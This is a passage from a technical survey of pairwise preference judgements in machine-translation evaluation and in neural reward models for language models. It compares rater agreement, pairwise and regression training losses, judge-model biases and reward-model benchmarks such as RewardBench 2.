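where P(A) is how often two judges give the same verdict on a pair (better, worse or tied) and P(E) is how often they would do so by chance. If judges call 20% of pairs ties and split the rest evenly, P(E) = 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.36. These are the average values over all language pairs:

| Year and judges | Between judges | Same judge, repeated |
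|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0.395 | 0.583 |
| 2012 | 0.330 | 0.407 |
| 2013, researchers | 0.403 | 0.560 |
| 2013, paid online workers | 0.251 | 0.464 |
| 2014, researchers | 0.367 | 0.522 |
| 2015, researchers | 0.405 | 0.595 |

If P(E) is 0.36, the 2015 figures would mean that two judges agree on about 62% of pairs and that one judge repeats an earlier verdict about 74% of the time. They are among the best figures WMT obtained by ranking, partly because merging near-identical outputs removed some of the hardest comparisons. Agreement fell quickly as sentences got longer.

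In 2016 the organisers still listed low agreement among the ranking task's problems, along with the time it took and the difficulty of covering many systems. When Bojar and colleagues announced a trial of direct assessment, they noted that the number of system pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, whereas the number of ratings grows in proportion to it. In direct assessment, a judge rates one translation at a time on a continuous scale from 0 to 100. The slides *Direct Assessment* (2016) report that the method's system rankings correlated highly with those from the ranking task, and that it yielded almost as many significant differences between systems without the advantage of merged outputs. WMT made direct assessment its official method in 2017.

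Direct assessment also had problems. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, say that it needs 15 or more judgements per item to be reliable, and that as systems improved it wrongly ranked good human translations below machine output. In 2021 WMT therefore introduced Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which experts mark each error in a translation with its category and severity, and the score is calculated from those errors.

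WMT moved from five-point ratings to comparisons, and then to ratings on a finer scale. The judges, systems and instructions also changed, so we can't tell from this history which kind of judgement is more reliable.

### The same translations, rated and compared

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) tested this directly in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. An earlier attempt to improve a translation system with 148,000 ratings on a five-star scale from users of a shopping site had given disappointing results, and Kreutzer and colleagues suspected that the ratings were too unreliable.

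Two neural systems, one general and one adapted to TED talks, translated German TED talks into English. From their output, 400 pairs of translations were chosen that were similar in length but differed as much as possible in an automatic quality score. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and 14 others compared them in pairs, with "no preference" as an option. None of the raters saw a reference translation. One hundred of the pairs were repeated in each task to check whether raters were consistent with themselves.

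The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which works for any number of raters and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In the table, "standardised" means that they subtracted each rater's average and divided by the rater's standard deviation.

| Task | Between raters | Same rater, repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point | 0.231 | 0.401 |
| Five-point, standardised | 0.282 | 0.401 |
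| Pairs | 0.239 | 0.509 |
| Five-point, standardised, 8 most consistent raters | 0.506 | 0.553 |
| Pairs, 5 most consistent raters | 0.391 | 0.726 |
| Five-point, standardised, hardest items removed | 0.324 | 0.385 |
| Pairs, hardest items removed | 0.352 | 0.572 |

Before standardising, raters agreed about equally on the two tasks. Standardising removes the effect of some raters being more generous or strict than others. Avoiding that effect is one of the main arguments for comparisons, but after standardising, agreement was higher for ratings than for pairs. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and neither was the higher self-consistency of the raters who compared pairs (p = 0.16). Kreutzer and colleagues also computed α on an interval scale for the ratings and an ordinal scale for the pairs, so small differences between the rating rows and the pair rows mean little.

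The raters did find comparing slightly easier, giving it an average of 5.7 against 4.8 for rating on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy). Those who rated had trouble weighing different kinds of error, and those who compared had trouble with pairs that were similar or equally bad. In such cases, one person may consistently favour fluency and another accuracy, which would explain why people who compared agreed better with themselves than with one another. No simple standardisation corrects for this difference in preferences.

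### What a model learned from each

Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a reward estimator, a small neural network that predicts translation quality, on each kind of label. The estimator trained on ratings minimised the squared error against each translation's average standardised rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The estimator trained on pairs used the Bradley-Terry model, with the share of raters who preferred each translation as the target. Because 800 translations is a small training set, about 80% of the training batches came from a separate set of 90,000 translations labelled automatically with sentence-level BLEU.

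They tested the estimators on 1,314 new translations by correlating the predictions with TER, the number of edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, divided by the reference's length. Lower TER is better, so a good estimator's predictions have a strongly negative correlation with it. They then used each estimator to train the general translation system by reinforcement learning, which raised the probability of translations with high estimated quality. Before this training, the system scored 27.0 BLEU on TED talks.

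| Source of labels | TER correlation, ratings | TER correlation, pairs | BLEU, ratings | BLEU, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.219 | −0.131 | 28.1 | 27.8 |
| Most consistent people | −0.234 | −0.126 | 28.1 | – |
| Sentence-level BLEU | −0.257 | −0.131 | 28.2 | 27.8 |

Training with ratings improved the translations by 1.1 BLEU, and training with pairwise preferences improved them by 0.8. Training directly on the 800 rated translations, without an estimator, gained only 0.5. The estimator helped because it could also score new translations. With all these methods, the system still scored well below the 32.5 BLEU it reached when it could compare unlimited samples with real references.

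Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that reliable labels lead to better estimators and so to better translations. The last row of the table doesn't quite fit that explanation, because its labels contain no human disagreement and the pairs were still much less useful than the ratings. The amount of information is a likelier cause. One group of raters labelled 800 distinct translations, while the other made 400 distinct comparisons. The simulated preferences were also very weak. Their target probability was the logistic function of the difference in BLEU, so if BLEU runs from 0 to 1, translations scoring 0.6 and 0.3 give a target of only 0.57. It is hard for a network to learn from targets that close to 0.5 with so little data.

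The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that people are much more reliable when they compare, but it is less useful for deciding which labels to collect in large numbers. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) criticises early work on summarisation and language models for promoting pairwise preferences without evaluating their reliability. In 2022, however, OpenAI reported that its labellers for InstructGPT agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. If chance agreement is 50%, that is a kappa of about 0.45, a little higher than that of WMT's judges.

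### Comparing while marking errors

Kreutzer and colleagues' raters were students, and each group did only one task. Song and colleagues had the same three professional translators judge each translation in three ways. In ordinary MQM, they marked the errors in one translation at a time. In side-by-side MQM, they marked the errors in two translations of the same text, shown together. In the third task, they again saw two translations but only said whether one was better than the other, much better, or about the same. For each of two language pairs, the researchers chose five pairs of systems of similar quality, because small differences are the hardest to judge.

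To compare the methods, they reduced every judgement to better, worse or tied and computed Krippendorff's α.

| | MQM, one at a time | MQM, side by side | Preference only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese–English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Agreement, English–German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Ties, English–German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |

Asking translators only for a preference raised agreement by 0.02 for Chinese and less than 0.01 for German. The only sizeable gain came when translators saw two translations together and still marked the errors.

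Song and colleagues' data on repeated errors help explain this. Two translations of a sentence often share an error, and a translator who marks it in one but misses it in the other creates a false difference between them. Translators marked shared errors consistently 27% of the time for Chinese and 45% for German when they saw one translation at a time, and 68% and 79% when they saw the two side by side. The greater consistency also accounts for some of the additional ties, since two equally good translations are more likely to get equal scores.

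The translators did the ordinary MQM task in 2023 and the other two in 2024, so some of the change may come from experience. But if experience explained most of it, the preference task should have benefited too, and it hardly did.

Preferences alone were still nearly as good for ranking whole systems, and Song and colleagues estimate that they cost about a third less than MQM. The three methods ranked the Chinese–English systems identically and disagreed about only one of the five German pairs, where the preference task found no significant difference.

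### Translation metrics trained on pairs

With enough human judgements, one can train a metric to replace BLEU. In 2020, Ricardo Rei and colleagues introduced COMET, a family of such metrics. One variant was trained on preference pairs, which the WMT organisers had derived from direct ratings by keeping only pairs of translations whose ratings differed by at least 25 points out of 100.

COMET's ranking variant turns the source s, the reference r and each translation into vectors with a multilingual language model. If people preferred translation a to translation b, the loss is

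max(0, d(s, a) − d(s, b) + ε) + max(0, d(r, a) − d(r, b) + ε),

where d is the distance between two vectors and ε is a margin. This is the hinge loss applied twice, since a has to be closer than b to the source and also to the reference. A translation's final score depends on the harmonic mean of its two distances. The better-known COMET models instead predict human ratings by regression, and regression became the standard approach for translation metrics.

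Tan and Monz (2025), in *ReMedy*, went back to pairs. Their metric is built like a reward model: a pretrained language model reads the source, the translation and optionally a reference, and a final layer returns one number. For translations with human ratings h⁺ and h⁻ and predicted scores r⁺ and r⁻, the main loss is

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻ − (h⁺ − h⁻)),

where σ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with a margin, as in Llama 2, except that the margin is the actual difference in ratings. The human labels are still ratings of single translations. ReMedy therefore tests whether a pairwise loss helps, separately from whether people should compare.

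A second term penalises scores above 3 or below −3, and it mattered much more than the margin. These results are for a two-billion-parameter model on the WMT 2022 data. System accuracy is the share of system pairs that the metric ranks in the same order as people did. Segment accuracy is the equivalent for translations of single passages, with ties taken into account.

| Training loss | System accuracy | Segment accuracy | Mean score | Standard deviation |
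|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise loss only | 79.6% | 52.2% | 17.18 | 5.37 |
| With range penalty | 90.9% | 54.9% | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| With range penalty and margin | 89.8% | 55.2% | 1.93 | 0.63 |

Adding the same number to both scores in a pair leaves the gap between them unchanged, so it can't lower the loss. This rules out Tan and Monz's explanation for the large scores in the first row, which is that raising all of them lowers the loss. Wider gaps do lower the loss, and nothing in it stops the average score from drifting. Wide gaps could also explain why system accuracy suffered most, because a system's score is an average over many passages, and a few passages with inflated gaps can dominate it.

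The next table compares ReMedy with other metrics on the same 2022 data. The last two rows show language models that received only a prompt asking for a quality score.

| Metric | Method | System accuracy | Segment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22, 0.5 billion parameters | regression | 82.8% | 54.5% |
| ReMedy, 0.5 billion | pairs | 85.8% | 55.4% |
| MetricX, 13 billion | regression | 85.0% | 58.8% |
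| ReMedy, 9 billion | pairs | 91.2% | 58.9% |
| PaLM-2 Unicorn | regression | 87.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 | prompt | 89.8% | 55.6% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | prompt | 90.1% | 50.8% |

The two smallest models start from the same pretrained network, so they offer the closest comparison between regression and pairwise training. The pairwise model scores 3 points higher on systems and 0.9 higher on segments. But COMET also combines separate vectors for the source, translation and reference, so the loss may not explain the whole difference. On the 2024 data with MQM labels, the largest ReMedy model led on segments, with 60.2% against 58.5% for MetricX, and was just behind the best metric on systems. On another part of the 2024 data, which used a different kind of human rating, it did slightly worse than MetricX and COMET's successor, XCOMET.

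Kreutzer and colleagues found that regression worked better than training on pairs, and Tan and Monz found the opposite, but the two results are compatible. Kreutzer and colleagues had 800 translations and could standardise every rater's scores. Tan and Monz used several years of WMT data, which has thousands of rated translations, and therefore many pairs, but whose raters and rating scales vary. A pairwise loss ignores any shift that affects both translations equally, which helps more when the ratings come from many sources.

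A metric like this can in turn label training data. Tan and Monz used ReMedy to score three translations of each sentence, then trained a translation model on the resulting preferences. Using ReMedy's labels instead of XCOMET's raised BLEU by 1.2 and 1.4 on two test sets, but raised the XCOMET score by only 0.1 on each.

### Language models as judges

General-purpose language models can also label pairs without training on human judgements. For example, GPT-4 provided the ratings in UltraFeedback. Such labels are cheap to produce in large quantities, but judge models have their own biases.

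One bias of judge models is to prefer an answer because of its position in the prompt. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues showed judge models pairs of similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of the pairs, and an early version of Claude for only 24%. Suppose the log-odds that a judge picks answer a are m + δ when a comes first and m − δ when it comes second, where m depends on the answers and δ on the position. With δ = 0.85, the judge picks the first of two equally good answers 70% of the time. Averaging the log-odds over both orders cancels the bias and leaves m. Showing each pair once, in random order, takes half as many judgments, but it turns the bias into noise instead of removing it.

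Swapping the order of two answers doesn't remove a judge's preference for the longer one. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and added a reworded copy of the list to each, to make them longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude each preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 9%, though these models are now old. Because of this bias, AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length. It fits a logistic model to the judge's verdicts, with the difference in length as one input, then predicts what the verdicts would be if the lengths were equal. This can overcorrect, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it says more.

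How well prompted models agree with people depends a lot on whether they rank whole systems or score single segments. In Tan and Monz's table, GPT-4 and PaLM do better than most trained metrics on systems but worse on segments. The contrast is sharper in the 2023 data, where GPT-4, prompted to find MQM-style errors, reached 89.9% on systems in the eight language pairs with non-expert ratings but only 38.0% on segments, compared with ReMedy's 57.8%. In 2024, GPT-4 with a newer prompt reached 57.6% on segments with MQM labels, three points below ReMedy.

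Human labels are so noisy that no metric could get near 100% accuracy on segments. A mediocre judge of single segments can still rank systems well, because its errors partly cancel when averaged over a test set. But a reward model learns from individual pairs, so segment accuracy is the better guide to the quality of its training labels.

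## Neural reward models for language models

People can't judge every answer a language model writes during training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a language model on two million of its own outputs but had at most 60,000 human judgements. A reward model learns from the judged outputs and then scores all the others.

### Turning a language model into a scoring function

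The usual starting point is a language model that has already learned from a large amount of text. It reads the input and the candidate as one sequence of tokens. For each token it computes a vector of a thousand or more numbers, which depends on that token and all the earlier ones. When the model writes text, a final matrix called the unembedding layer turns the latest vector into a score for every token that could come next. GPT-2, the model that Ziegler and colleagues used, has 50,257 such tokens. To make a reward model, developers remove this layer and put a single list of weights v in its place. The score is

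s(x, y) = v · e(x, y),

where e(x, y) is the vector at the last token. Developers choose the last token because no earlier vector depends on the whole answer.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) built a reward model like this with 6.7 billion parameters in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Its vectors have 4,096 numbers, so the new part has about 4,096 weights, which start at small random values. All the other parameters come from a model already trained to write summaries.

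The formula is the same weighted sum that translation researchers used, with e(x, y) in place of hand-designed features. If training changed only v, the score gap would be v · (e(x, a) − e(x, b)), and logistic regression on difference vectors could find v, as in PRO. Training a reward model normally changes the rest of the network too, so the features improve along with the weights.

For each preference pair, the network scores candidates a and b separately, each together with the input, using the same parameters. Suppose the scores are 1.2 and 0.4 and the judge preferred a. The gap of 0.8 corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.69 that a is preferred, and the logistic loss is 0.37. The gradient then pushes the two scores further apart. Because each score depends on only one candidate and the input, the trained model can score an answer on its own.

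Adding a constant to both scores doesn't change a pairwise loss, so the zero point of a trained model's scores is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shift the scores so that the human-written reference summaries average zero, and OpenAI did the same for InstructGPT with labeller-written answers. Ziegler and colleagues also rescale the scores, so that outputs of the original language model have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. After this rescaling, a gap of 1 no longer corresponds to a probability of 0.73 that the higher-scoring output is preferred. All these corrections apply the same shift to every input, so they can't remove offsets that differ between inputs.

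Stiennon and colleagues trained three to ten copies of each reward model and kept the one that did best on validation data, because the random starting weights and the order of the examples both affected the result. They trained each copy for only one pass through the data.

### Rewards for robots and games

This recipe comes from research on robots and video games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people which of two video clips, each lasting one or two seconds, showed better behaviour. Their network gave a reward to each moment of a clip, and the clip's score was the sum of those rewards. They modelled the probability that a person would prefer one clip to another as the logistic function of the difference between their scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

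The researchers used 700 human comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average. The robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward, but the results on the games were more mixed. The method also worked for behaviour that nobody had written a reward function for. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

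Christiano and colleagues changed the Bradley-Terry model to allow for careless mistakes. They assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, so the probability becomes

0.9 × P + 0.05,

where P is the Bradley-Terry probability. However confident the model is, it then expects at least 5% of the labels to go the other way. This addresses a weakness of the logistic loss, which keeps pulling hard on mislabelled pairs. If the model orders a pair correctly with a gap of 5 but the label is wrong, the pull on the gap is 0.99 under the ordinary loss and only 0.11 under the modified one. The drawback is that the model also learns little from a correct label that it strongly disagrees with. The later reward models for text went back to the ordinary loss.

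The researchers trained three reward models on different samples of the data and showed people the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random, though it is a reasonable way to use limited human time.

They also tested whether comparisons are better training data than scores, using a simulated judge that knew the true reward. On the robot tasks, a model that learned from comparisons did much better than one that learned to predict the total reward of a clip. The researchers think this is because the rewards varied a lot in size, which makes regression hard. In the Atari games, where they reduced the rewards essentially to their signs, neither method was consistently better. This fits the results from translation, where a pairwise loss helped most when the raw scores weren't on a consistent scale.

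### Reward models for text

Ziegler and colleagues moved the method to language. They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and asked people to pick the best of four outputs, because reading four answers to one prompt takes less time than reading two answers to each of two prompts. If the judge picks candidate b, the loss is

−log( exp(s_b) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄)) ),

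which is the first step of the Plackett-Luce model.

An earlier version of the project asked labellers to rate outputs from 1 to 10. Two good labellers often used the scale differently, many ratings were sevens and eights, and labellers changed their standards as the outputs changed. Careless labellers were also hard to detect, since someone who always answered 7 or 8 could look competent.

Choosing the best of four was still difficult. Two labellers made the same choice 38% of the time when picking the most positive continuation of a story and 46% of the time when picking the best summary. Chance would give 25%. Two of the researchers agreed just over 60% of the time on both tasks. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is about 0.17 and 0.28 for the labellers, compared with 0.25 to 0.41 for WMT's judges.

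For the style task, 5,000 judgements were enough to train a model whose continuations people preferred to the original model's for 88% of the story excerpts. For summarization, the model trained on 60,000 judgements learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the text, yet labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labellers were checking for copying, since a copied sentence is nearly always accurate and quick to verify, in which case the reward model had learned the same shortcut.

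Stiennon and colleagues therefore put much of their effort into the labels. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed those who did worst. Before comparing two summaries, a labeller had to write down what each seemed to mean without seeing the original post. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The dataset contains 64,832 comparisons. Labellers agreed with one another on 72% of the training comparisons.

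The team trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1 points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, moving from the smallest dataset to the largest adds about three points, and moving from the smallest model to the largest adds about eleven.

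Other tests measured what the reward models could detect. When labellers made small edits that improved a summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. The swap would barely change the score from a word-overlap metric like BLEU. But the same model scored a post's title above the title written twice only 58.4% of the time, barely better than chance. Nobody would submit a repeated title as a summary, so the training data gave the model little evidence that it was bad.

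The reward model also did well on news articles, although it was trained only on Reddit posts. It agreed with labellers on 66.5% of pairs of news summaries, close to the 66.9% rate at which labellers agreed with one another. ROUGE, the standard automatic metric for summaries, agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs of Reddit summaries from a model trained only to imitate human summaries. Its agreement fell to about 50% on summaries from a model trained with human feedback, while the reward models still reached 62% on those summaries.

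InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to any request a customer might make. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the reward model had six billion parameters and learned from rankings of four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. These rankings give between 198,000 and 1.2 million pairs. OpenAI also tried reward models with 175 billion parameters, but training them could be unstable.

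To test whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular people, OpenAI divided its labellers into five groups, trained the model on data from four and tested it on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the group left out and 72.4% for the groups used in training. The small drop suggests that most of what the model learned applies to other labellers, at least those hired in the same way.

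| | Robots and games, 2017 | Style and summaries, 2019 | Summaries, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | none | GPT-2, 774 million parameters | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 6 billion |
| Each judgement | better of two clips | best of four texts | better of two summaries | ranking of four to nine answers |
| Amount of data | 700 (robots), 5,500 (games) | 5,000 (style), 60,000 (summaries) | 64,832 comparisons | 33,000 prompts |
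| Agreement between labellers | – | 38% and 46%, chance 25% | 72%, chance 50% | 73%, chance 50% |
| Reward model's agreement with labellers | – | – | 66.5% on news articles | 72.4%, or 69.6% for new labellers |

InstructGPT's reward model predicted a labeller's choice with 72.4% accuracy, about as well as another labeller would, since the labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A model could do better than this. Suppose every labeller picks the answer that most people would prefer with the same probability q, and their mistakes are independent. Then two labellers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)² = 0.726, which gives q = 0.84, so a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match a single labeller 84% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues also found that majority labels were more reliable than individual ones. When they took the majority of three labellers instead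 of one, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. They still usually collected one label per pair, because they valued having more pairs over having cleaner labels.

### Reward models and PRO, part by part

| Part | PRO, 2011 | InstructGPT's reward model, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 15 to several thousand, chosen by hand | the network's own vector at the last token |
| Scorer | weighted sum | six-billion-parameter network ending in a weighted sum |
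| Source of labels | BLEU+1 | rankings by paid labellers |
| Pair selection | 5,000 random pairs per sentence, of which 50 with wide quality gaps | all 6 to 36 pairs from each ranking |
| Loss | logistic loss on difference vectors | logistic loss on the score gap |
| Use of the score | weights for the decoder's search | reward for reinforcement learning |

The losses differ only in the scorer that produces the gap. Hopkins and May described their contribution as replacing MERT's optimiser with a linear binary classifier. The methods also have a similar purpose. BLEU+1 needs a reference translation, which exists only for the tuning sentences, and PRO finds weights that let the decoder work without one. A reward model lets training continue without asking people to judge each new answer.

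The biggest difference is that a neural reward model can change its features, whereas PRO can only change how much each given feature counts. PRO therefore fails when no weighting of those features puts the candidates in the right order, as in the toy example with the French sentences. A neural reward model also starts with knowledge of language that no tuning set could supply. Stiennon and colleagues' model could already identify who did what to whom in a story because it began as a language model, so the 64,832 comparisons only had to train it to score summaries higher for getting this right.

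PRO and neural reward models select pairs differently mainly because of cost. PRO could get billions of labelled pairs free, so it had to discard nearly all of them. Human labels are expensive, and discarding them seems to be a mistake. When Stiennon and colleagues dropped labels that the labellers were unsure about, accuracy fell. Dropping the labellers who agreed least with the others didn't help either.

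PRO's weights also have to work inside the decoder, while a reward model scores only finished answers, so its score can depend on anything in the text. But the score doesn't directly show which part of an answer was good, so the generator has to learn this by trying many answers.

### Who borrowed from whom

With such similar losses, one might suspect that reward models descend from translation tuning. The citations in the papers don't support this.

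The three papers on reward models for text build on earlier work that began with the 2017 paper on robots and games, and Paul Christiano is an author of all four. Ziegler and colleagues say that their way of asking for comparisons follows the 2017 paper. Stiennon and colleagues call their work most similar to Ziegler and colleagues', and InstructGPT's method follows both of these papers.

Christiano and colleagues place their work in preference-based reinforcement learning, which trains agents from rankings or comparisons of their behaviour. They say that they use the same basic approach as Riad Akrour and colleagues did in 2012 and 2014, and that they collect feedback in a way that closely follows Aaron Wilson and colleagues' 2012 work. Those earlier systems learned much simpler rewards, typically weighted sums of hand-coded features, similar to the scoring functions in translation. For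 the loss, they cite Bradley and Terry, the choice rule of Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard, and the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the difference between two players' points predicts who will win. They cite no research on translation.

Stiennon and colleagues give a second source for their reward modelling approach, writing that it "was developed in prior work on learning to rank" and citing Tie-Yan Liu's textbook and Joachims's work on search clicks. Hopkins and May say that PRO is based on the pairwise approach of Herbrich and colleagues from 1999, and Joachims's ranking SVM solves nearly the same problem. PRO and the reward models therefore both derive from research on ranking, though reward models also inherit the Bradley-Terry model through reinforcement learning.

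The later papers cite translation research, but mostly work newer than PRO. Ziegler and colleagues cite Kreutzer and colleagues' 2018 study, in which a network learned from human judgements of translations and then served as the reward for a translation system. Ziegler and colleagues took broadly the same approach with GPT-2 a year later. They also cite a 2017 paper on training neural translators with simulated human feedback, co-written by Hal Daumé, who had developed SEARN. Stiennon and colleagues cite the same 2017 paper and the earlier study that used star ratings from a shopping site. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes this line of research as "influenced by similar work" on dialogue, translation and other tasks. The documented connection to translation is therefore through neural translation and reinforcement learning. PRO, MERT and MIRA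 don't appear in the references of the 2017, 2019 or 2020 papers.

A missing citation doesn't prove that nobody had read PRO. An unusual feature that both methods share and their common ancestors lack would suggest borrowing. But none of PRO's unusual features, such as sampling thousands of pairs and keeping the 50 with the widest gaps, or mixing 10% of the new weights with 90% of the old, appears in the reward models. The methods do share the logistic loss on a score gap, but this was available to both from older sources. It therefore seems most likely that the two fields arrived at similar methods independently. More recently, translation researchers Tan and Monz based their metric ReMedy on the design of a reward model.

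### More data and better-checked data

The basic architecture has changed little since 2020. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the output layer of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with one that returns a single number, then trains the model with the Bradley-Terry loss, citing Stiennon and colleagues for the method. The biggest changes have been in the amount of data and in who labels it.

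*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and a dataset of 40 million preference pairs. A selection process kept 26 million of them, about 400 times as many as Stiennon and colleagues collected. People can't check that many pairs, so human annotators provided high-quality labels for some, and language models guided by those labels then judged the rest.

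The developers report that their 1.7-billion-parameter model scores higher on average than the best earlier model, which has 70 billion parameters, and that their eight-billion-parameter model came first among open reward models on all seven benchmarks they used. At Stiennon and colleagues' rate of 1.8 points per doubling in size, a model with 70 billion parameters, about 41 times as large as the smaller one, should score nearly ten points higher. Better and more plentiful data seem to have made up the difference, though newer base models probably helped too. These results are the developers' own, and a dataset built from many public sources could contain prompts that resemble those in the benchmarks, which would raise the scores without making the model better at scoring new answers.

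Zhang and colleagues' reward model shows how elaborate automatic labelling has become. It scores reasoning traces, the long working-out that some language models write before answering. The researchers wanted to measure the quality of the reasoning separately from the correctness of the answer, so they used only traces that led to a correct answer. The labels come from DeepSeek-V3.2, a large language model, in several steps:

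1. A program splits each trace into steps.
2. For each step, a language model decides which earlier steps it follows from. The result is a graph that shows where the reasoning branches and where the branches come together again.
3. A language model summarises the parts of the graph, so that the judge can assess the overall structure without reading every line. The judge also gets the full text of the main path to the answer.
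4. The judge compares two traces on four points: whether the structure is efficient, whether it is logical, whether the single steps are concise and whether they are correct.
5. The judge combines the four verdicts into one preference. The researchers repeat the comparison several times in both orders and keep the pair only if the verdicts agree and aren't ties.

The training set contained 103,000 pairs from 64,000 prompts, with at most four per prompt. Using the reward model to pick the best of several traces improved results on some tasks by up to 19.3%, and using its score in reinforcement learning improved them by up to 3.9%.

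Judging a trace of 60 steps takes 59 decisions in the second step alone, before the judge has compared anything. Doing this for each output during reinforcement learning would be far too slow. The trained reward model processes a trace once and returns a number, so the slow judging is needed only while the researchers build the dataset. Such a reward model is a faster approximation of the judge, much as PRO's weights were of BLEU.

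### Reading both candidates at once

A scalar reward model scores each candidate separately. If two long solutions differ in only one digit, it has to give them different scores without information about where they differ. A pair-input model takes the prompt and both candidates as input and predicts which candidate is better, so it can compare them line by line. Jiang, Lin and Ren's PairReranker works this way.

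Pair-input models need more passes than scalar models. To rank 16 answers, a scalar model needs 16 passes. A pair-input model needs 120 to compare each answer with every other, or 240 if it processes each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first position. A knockout tournament can find a winner with 15 comparisons, but one wrong result can eliminate the best answer.

Pair-input models also don't score an answer on its own. Reinforcement learning needs a number for each output, so it has to be constructed, for example from the share of comparisons that an answer wins against a fixed set of others. That number depends on which answers are in the set. This may be why pair-input models have been more popular for reranking, where all the candidates are available to compare, than for training generators.

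### Writing an assessment first

Scalar and pair-input models both judge answers in a single pass. A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write, and it writes an assessment before giving a score or naming the better answer. For an arithmetic question, it can work through the calculation before deciding which answer is right.

Several developers presented models like this in 2025. DeepSeek-GRM, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes principles for judging answers to the question, then a critique and a score for each answer. RM-R1 writes a rubric for conversational questions, but for maths and programming it solves the problem itself before judging the answers. J1, from Meta, is trained to give the same verdict when the order of the answers is swapped. RightDiff is an example from 2026.

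The training signal still comes from preference pairs, but each label only identifies the preferred answer, so the model has no correct assessment to imitate. Instead, the model writes several assessments of the same pair, and reinforcement learning makes those that end in the right verdict more likely. A model can therefore get full reward for a bad argument that reaches the right verdict, and guessing between two answers gives the right verdict half the time.

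A generative model is also slower than a scalar model, because it has to write its assessment one token at a time, while a scalar model can process all the tokens of an answer in parallel. If each assessment has 600 tokens, judging 16 answers separately requires writing 9,600 tokens, and averaging eight assessments of each answer to reduce noise requires 76,800. Averaging is useful because written scores from 1 to 10 often tie, whereas a scalar model returns a decimal number and almost never produces ties.

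It isn't clear that the extra computation produces better scores. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, whose models are scalar, reported first place among open reward models in July 2025, after DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 and J1 had come out. This doesn't settle which design is better, since the Skywork models also had an unusually large dataset. A fair test would train both kinds from the same language model on the same pairs, then compare them using equal computation. Generative models have a clearer advantage in flexibility, because developers can change the criteria by changing the prompt, whereas a scalar model needs new training data. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for instance, gives language-model judges written guidance called "skills", which the researchers developed on a few hundred examples.

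### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used test of reward models. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and a reward model passes if it scores the chosen answer higher. The items cover ordinary and difficult conversation, safety and reasoning. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, lists several later tests. RM-Bench, for example, tests whether a model's scores are sensitive to small changes in content but unaffected by differences in style, and RMB covers 49 realistic situations.

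A good score on such a test is useful only if it predicts how good a language model will be after training with the reward model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse language models. This doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because the best models differed little from one another and RewardBench took many of its items from existing public datasets. The small differences may have reflected familiarity with that material more than good judgement.

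In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this with new prompts written by people. The benchmark has 1,865 cases in six groups: factuality, staying on the subject, maths, following precise instructions, safety, and ties. Outside the ties group, each case has one good answer and three bad ones from several language models, and the reward model has to score the good one highest. Malik and colleagues report that reward models score about 20 points lower on average than on the first RewardBench, and that the new scores correlate highly with performance in later use.

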